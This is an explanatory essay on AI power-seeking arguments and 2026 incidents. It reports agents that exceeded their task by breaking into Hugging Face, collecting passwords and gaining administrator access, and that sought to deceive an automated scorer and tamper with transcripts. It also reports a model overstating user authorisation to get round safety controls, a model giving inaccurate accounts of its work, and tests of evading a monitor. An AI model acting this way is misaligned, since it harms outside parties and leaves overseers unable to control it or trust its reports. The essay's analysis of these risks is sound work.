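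On the left there is only one outcome, and its average value over all goals is 1/2, so the agent's power there is 1/2. On the right the agent can choose the best of three outcomes, which is worth 3/4 on average, so its power there is 3/4. Going right is also better for three-quarters of the goals, since each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best and three of them are on the right. With 99 outcomes on the right, the agent's power there and the share of goals for which going right is better would both be 99%.

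Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, in environments with certain symmetries, most goals make it optimal to keep options open, which often means avoiding shutdown.

### From random goals to trained systems

The result at the fork depends on choosing goals at random, and developers don't do that. Suppose developers reward agents for stopping when asked, and this training adds 0.5 to the value of the switched-off outcome. Going right is then better for only 27% of the goals, instead of 75%. Enough training of this kind would bring the figure to zero.

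The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined Bostrom's list in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He found that even an agent with randomly chosen desires would lean towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping its desires, and towards options that allow more choices later. He found no general tendency towards the other items on the list, which include acquiring resources. He concluded that these tendencies support the prediction of catastrophe only weakly at best.

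David Thorstad, another philosopher, criticised the theorems themselves in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Showing that power is useful for many goals is much easier than showing that an AI would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity. The agent at the fork prefers to stay on, but it has no reason to harm anyone, because the example contains no people.

The theorems also describe agents that pursue a fixed goal perfectly, but a trained neural network may have no single goal, or may have only habits that worked during training.

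Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár answered part of this criticism in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They considered only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training, rather than random goals. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that an agent facing a shutdown decision in a new situation is still likely to avoid shutdown. Training limits what the agent values in situations it has seen, but many goals would have earned the same rewards there. This answer is weaker if developers train agents in many shutdown situations, because fewer new ones remain.

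*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues that instrumental convergence contains some truth but may have limited predictive value, because people often can't tell which of two options would give an agent more power without knowing its goal. For example, whether a programmer's password is more useful than a warehouse depends on what the agent is trying to do. The paper argues that the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal. If so, instrumental convergence is of little use in predicting what a weak agent will do, but it becomes more relevant as agents become more powerful.

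These results make it reasonable to test for power-seeking, but they can't establish how likely it is in a particular model, because that depends on what training produced.

### What the agents of 2026 were after

The attack on Hugging Face gives the most detailed evidence so far about what motivates agents that break out of a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' private reasoning.

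The evaluation asked each agent to exploit a security flaw and retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves the break-in. By mistake, some tasks involved flaws that nobody could exploit. Agents with these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to generate a correct flag for any task. But they believed the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for ways to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked.

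The agents broke into another company to get around a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on. Without such a check, the flags would have passed.

Their reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined in because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some even risked failing their own task to run an experiment for the others, so wanting a high score for themselves can't be the whole explanation. At least 20% showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases METR saw, they always wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

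In pursuit of a narrow aim, the agents collected passwords, gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's servers and recruited helpers, much as instrumental convergence predicts. Nothing here suggests that they wanted to rule anyone. But they had no legitimate way to achieve their aim and didn't give up, so the objection that a limited goal can usually be reached faster without gathering power is little reassurance in this case.

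METR's evidence has gaps. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also didn't study how training produced the behaviour, or whether the agents under study would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Anthropic found two recurring problems in incidents where its Claude models had breached real organisations. One was biased reasoning, in which Claude tended to dismiss or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. The other was recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic considered these cases more serious than any similar ones in its earlier reports.

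OpenAI found a similar problem before release and, in September 2026, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In some tests, the model also gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model carried on without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe.

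The same model was better at complex tasks and less prone to stopping before the job is done, which OpenAI calls laziness. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had to balance persistence against staying within authorised limits. Customers want an agent that keeps going when it hits an obstacle, but sometimes that obstacle is a rule. Training that rewards finishing the job can therefore make an agent both more useful and more likely to exceed its limits.

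AISI found a related increase between two released models. In simulations with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. The Next Web reports 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the increase may reflect greater skill, because failed attempts weren't counted.

### How risk can rise while behaviour improves

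A better-behaved model can still be more dangerous. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* discusses an apparent contradiction in Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had made by every measure so far, but said it also posed the greatest alignment risk. The model rarely acted recklessly, but when it did, it was very capable of carrying out those actions.

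As models improve, people use them for more tasks, so even a rare fault occurs more often. People also check less of the work, as the insurer did when it stopped reviewing its AI's decisions on claims. The remaining faults are harder to spot if the model is skilled at hiding them. Each fault can also do more damage, because a useful agent gets wider permissions and is better at using them.

A made-up company can show how these effects combine:

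| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a month | 1 million | 20 million |
| Serious oversteps | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 1 in 100,000 tasks |
| Share the company misses | 1% | 10% |
| Missed oversteps a month | 1 | 20 |
| Average harm of each | £1,000 | £10,000 |
| Total harm a month | £1,000 | £200,000 |

The newer model oversteps a tenth as often, but the harm is 200 times as large. To keep the harm at £1,000, the model would have to overstep only once in 20 million tasks. The company could also limit the harm by keeping its old rate of checking, or by giving the agent fewer permissions.

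Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes cases in which the model worked around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what a user had authorised. In these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task, and Anthropic found no sign of an independent goal. The cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, but 0.01% of a billion outputs would still be 100,000.

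To test how well a model can hide its actions, Anthropic has it try to complete a secret second task while another model monitors it. With extended reasoning off, Mythos 5.1 succeeded unnoticed in 22% of attempts, compared with 15% for Mythos Preview, even though Mythos 5.1 faced a stronger monitor. With extended reasoning on, its rate was 13.9%, so hiding may be harder when a model reasons at length and the monitor has access to that reasoning. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better than Mythos Preview at undermining its oversight, partly because the monitoring had also improved.

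Greater capability can also reduce misalignment. A more capable model is better at working out what people mean, including what they forgot to say. Stories about a machine that destroys the world by taking an instruction literally seem less plausible now that models handle vague requests well. Narayanan and Kapoor add that companies would test a system in minor jobs before trusting it with important ones, and such a literal system would fail those tests. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

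However, a model can understand an instruction without following it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face understood that they were breaking the rules. Better understanding prevents mistakes about what people want, but it doesn't help if training has taught a model to value something else more. It can also make misbehaviour harder to find, since a model that understands its examiners can show them what they hope to see.

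Anthropic raised its risk ratings during 2026. In June, Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as "very low", after correcting a summary that had said "low". In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties and no greater overall capability than Fable 5. Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in its August risk report and kept it there for Mythos 5.1 in September.

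The rating covers the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Anthropic raised it because the summer's incidents had made the company less certain, though it still thought its arguments probably supported a lower rating. Its earlier assessments had not led it to expect these incidents, which is a good reason for caution even if each did little damage. Because Anthropic is rating its own products, the direction of the change is more informative than the words "low" and "very low".

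### The dispute in November 2026

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed led several forecasters to warn more urgently. The magazine Mother Jones collected some of their warnings.

Daniel Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, which published the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. He wrote that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", and that he was "scared, sad, and angry". According to thezvi, he had put the chance of progress speeding up as it did at only about 4%. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his median date for an AI that can take over all AI research from about 2030 to 2027. Their forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. They mainly raise the probability of Carlsmith's premise 1 and bring it forward by decades.

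Speaking for himself, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on OpenAI's board, saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months there would be "a disaster that kills very large numbers of people", or that someone or something would overthrow the government. He called for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state. His warning concerns premises 4 and 5, which cover damage on a huge scale and the loss of human control.

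Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, also addressed premise 5. If AI research goes through a feedback loop, she expects the resulting systems to be able to "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". METR's report did not establish such a loop.

These warnings are extreme even among people who study such risks. Mother Jones notes that most of these people think the gravest dangers are more likely a few years away than a few months. It also describes a small community (Christiano and Cotra are married to each other), so similar warnings from its members are not fully independent evidence. thezvi, who shares much of the concern, puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

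Critics of the intelligence-explosion scenario question how soon premise 1 will be fully true, and whether AI will then improve fast enough to make premise 5 likely. They cite the money and computing power behind recent gains, the reliance on simulated tests, and OpenAI's figures, which show only a slight increase in speed. Many of them still expect AI to surpass people in many fields.

Narayanan and Kapoor can accept premise 1 and reject the conclusion, because they expect people to control AI systems that aren't perfectly aligned. Carlsmith's premise 3 already allows for this. Whether a system seeks power depends on its objectives, abilities and circumstances, and developers can restrict its abilities and circumstances even if they get its objectives wrong. On this view, premises 3, 4 and 5 should all have low probabilities. Carlsmith's main worry about such restrictions is that they have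 drawbacks, so the least careful developers will skip them and put pressure on the rest to do the same.

The two sides also draw different lessons from 2026. Carlsmith thought that frightening failures could lead people to correct course, as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors. OpenAI's decision to shelve a model and both companies' pauses in training fit that pattern. Detection also got faster. OpenAI took a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Mint reports that when another agent got around its network restrictions on 20 September, monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

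Whether developers can correct failures quickly enough depends on how fast the systems change. Suppose they need six months to understand and fix a new kind of failure. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every four months, it will be 2.8 times as long by the time the fix is ready. If it doubles every two months, it will be eight times as long, and the fix may be for a kind of agent that nobody uses any more.

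Anthropic redacted the part of METR's report that contains much of the evidence on that speed. A sceptic quoted by Mother Jones complained that the report "is missing too much". Cotra agreed that the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".
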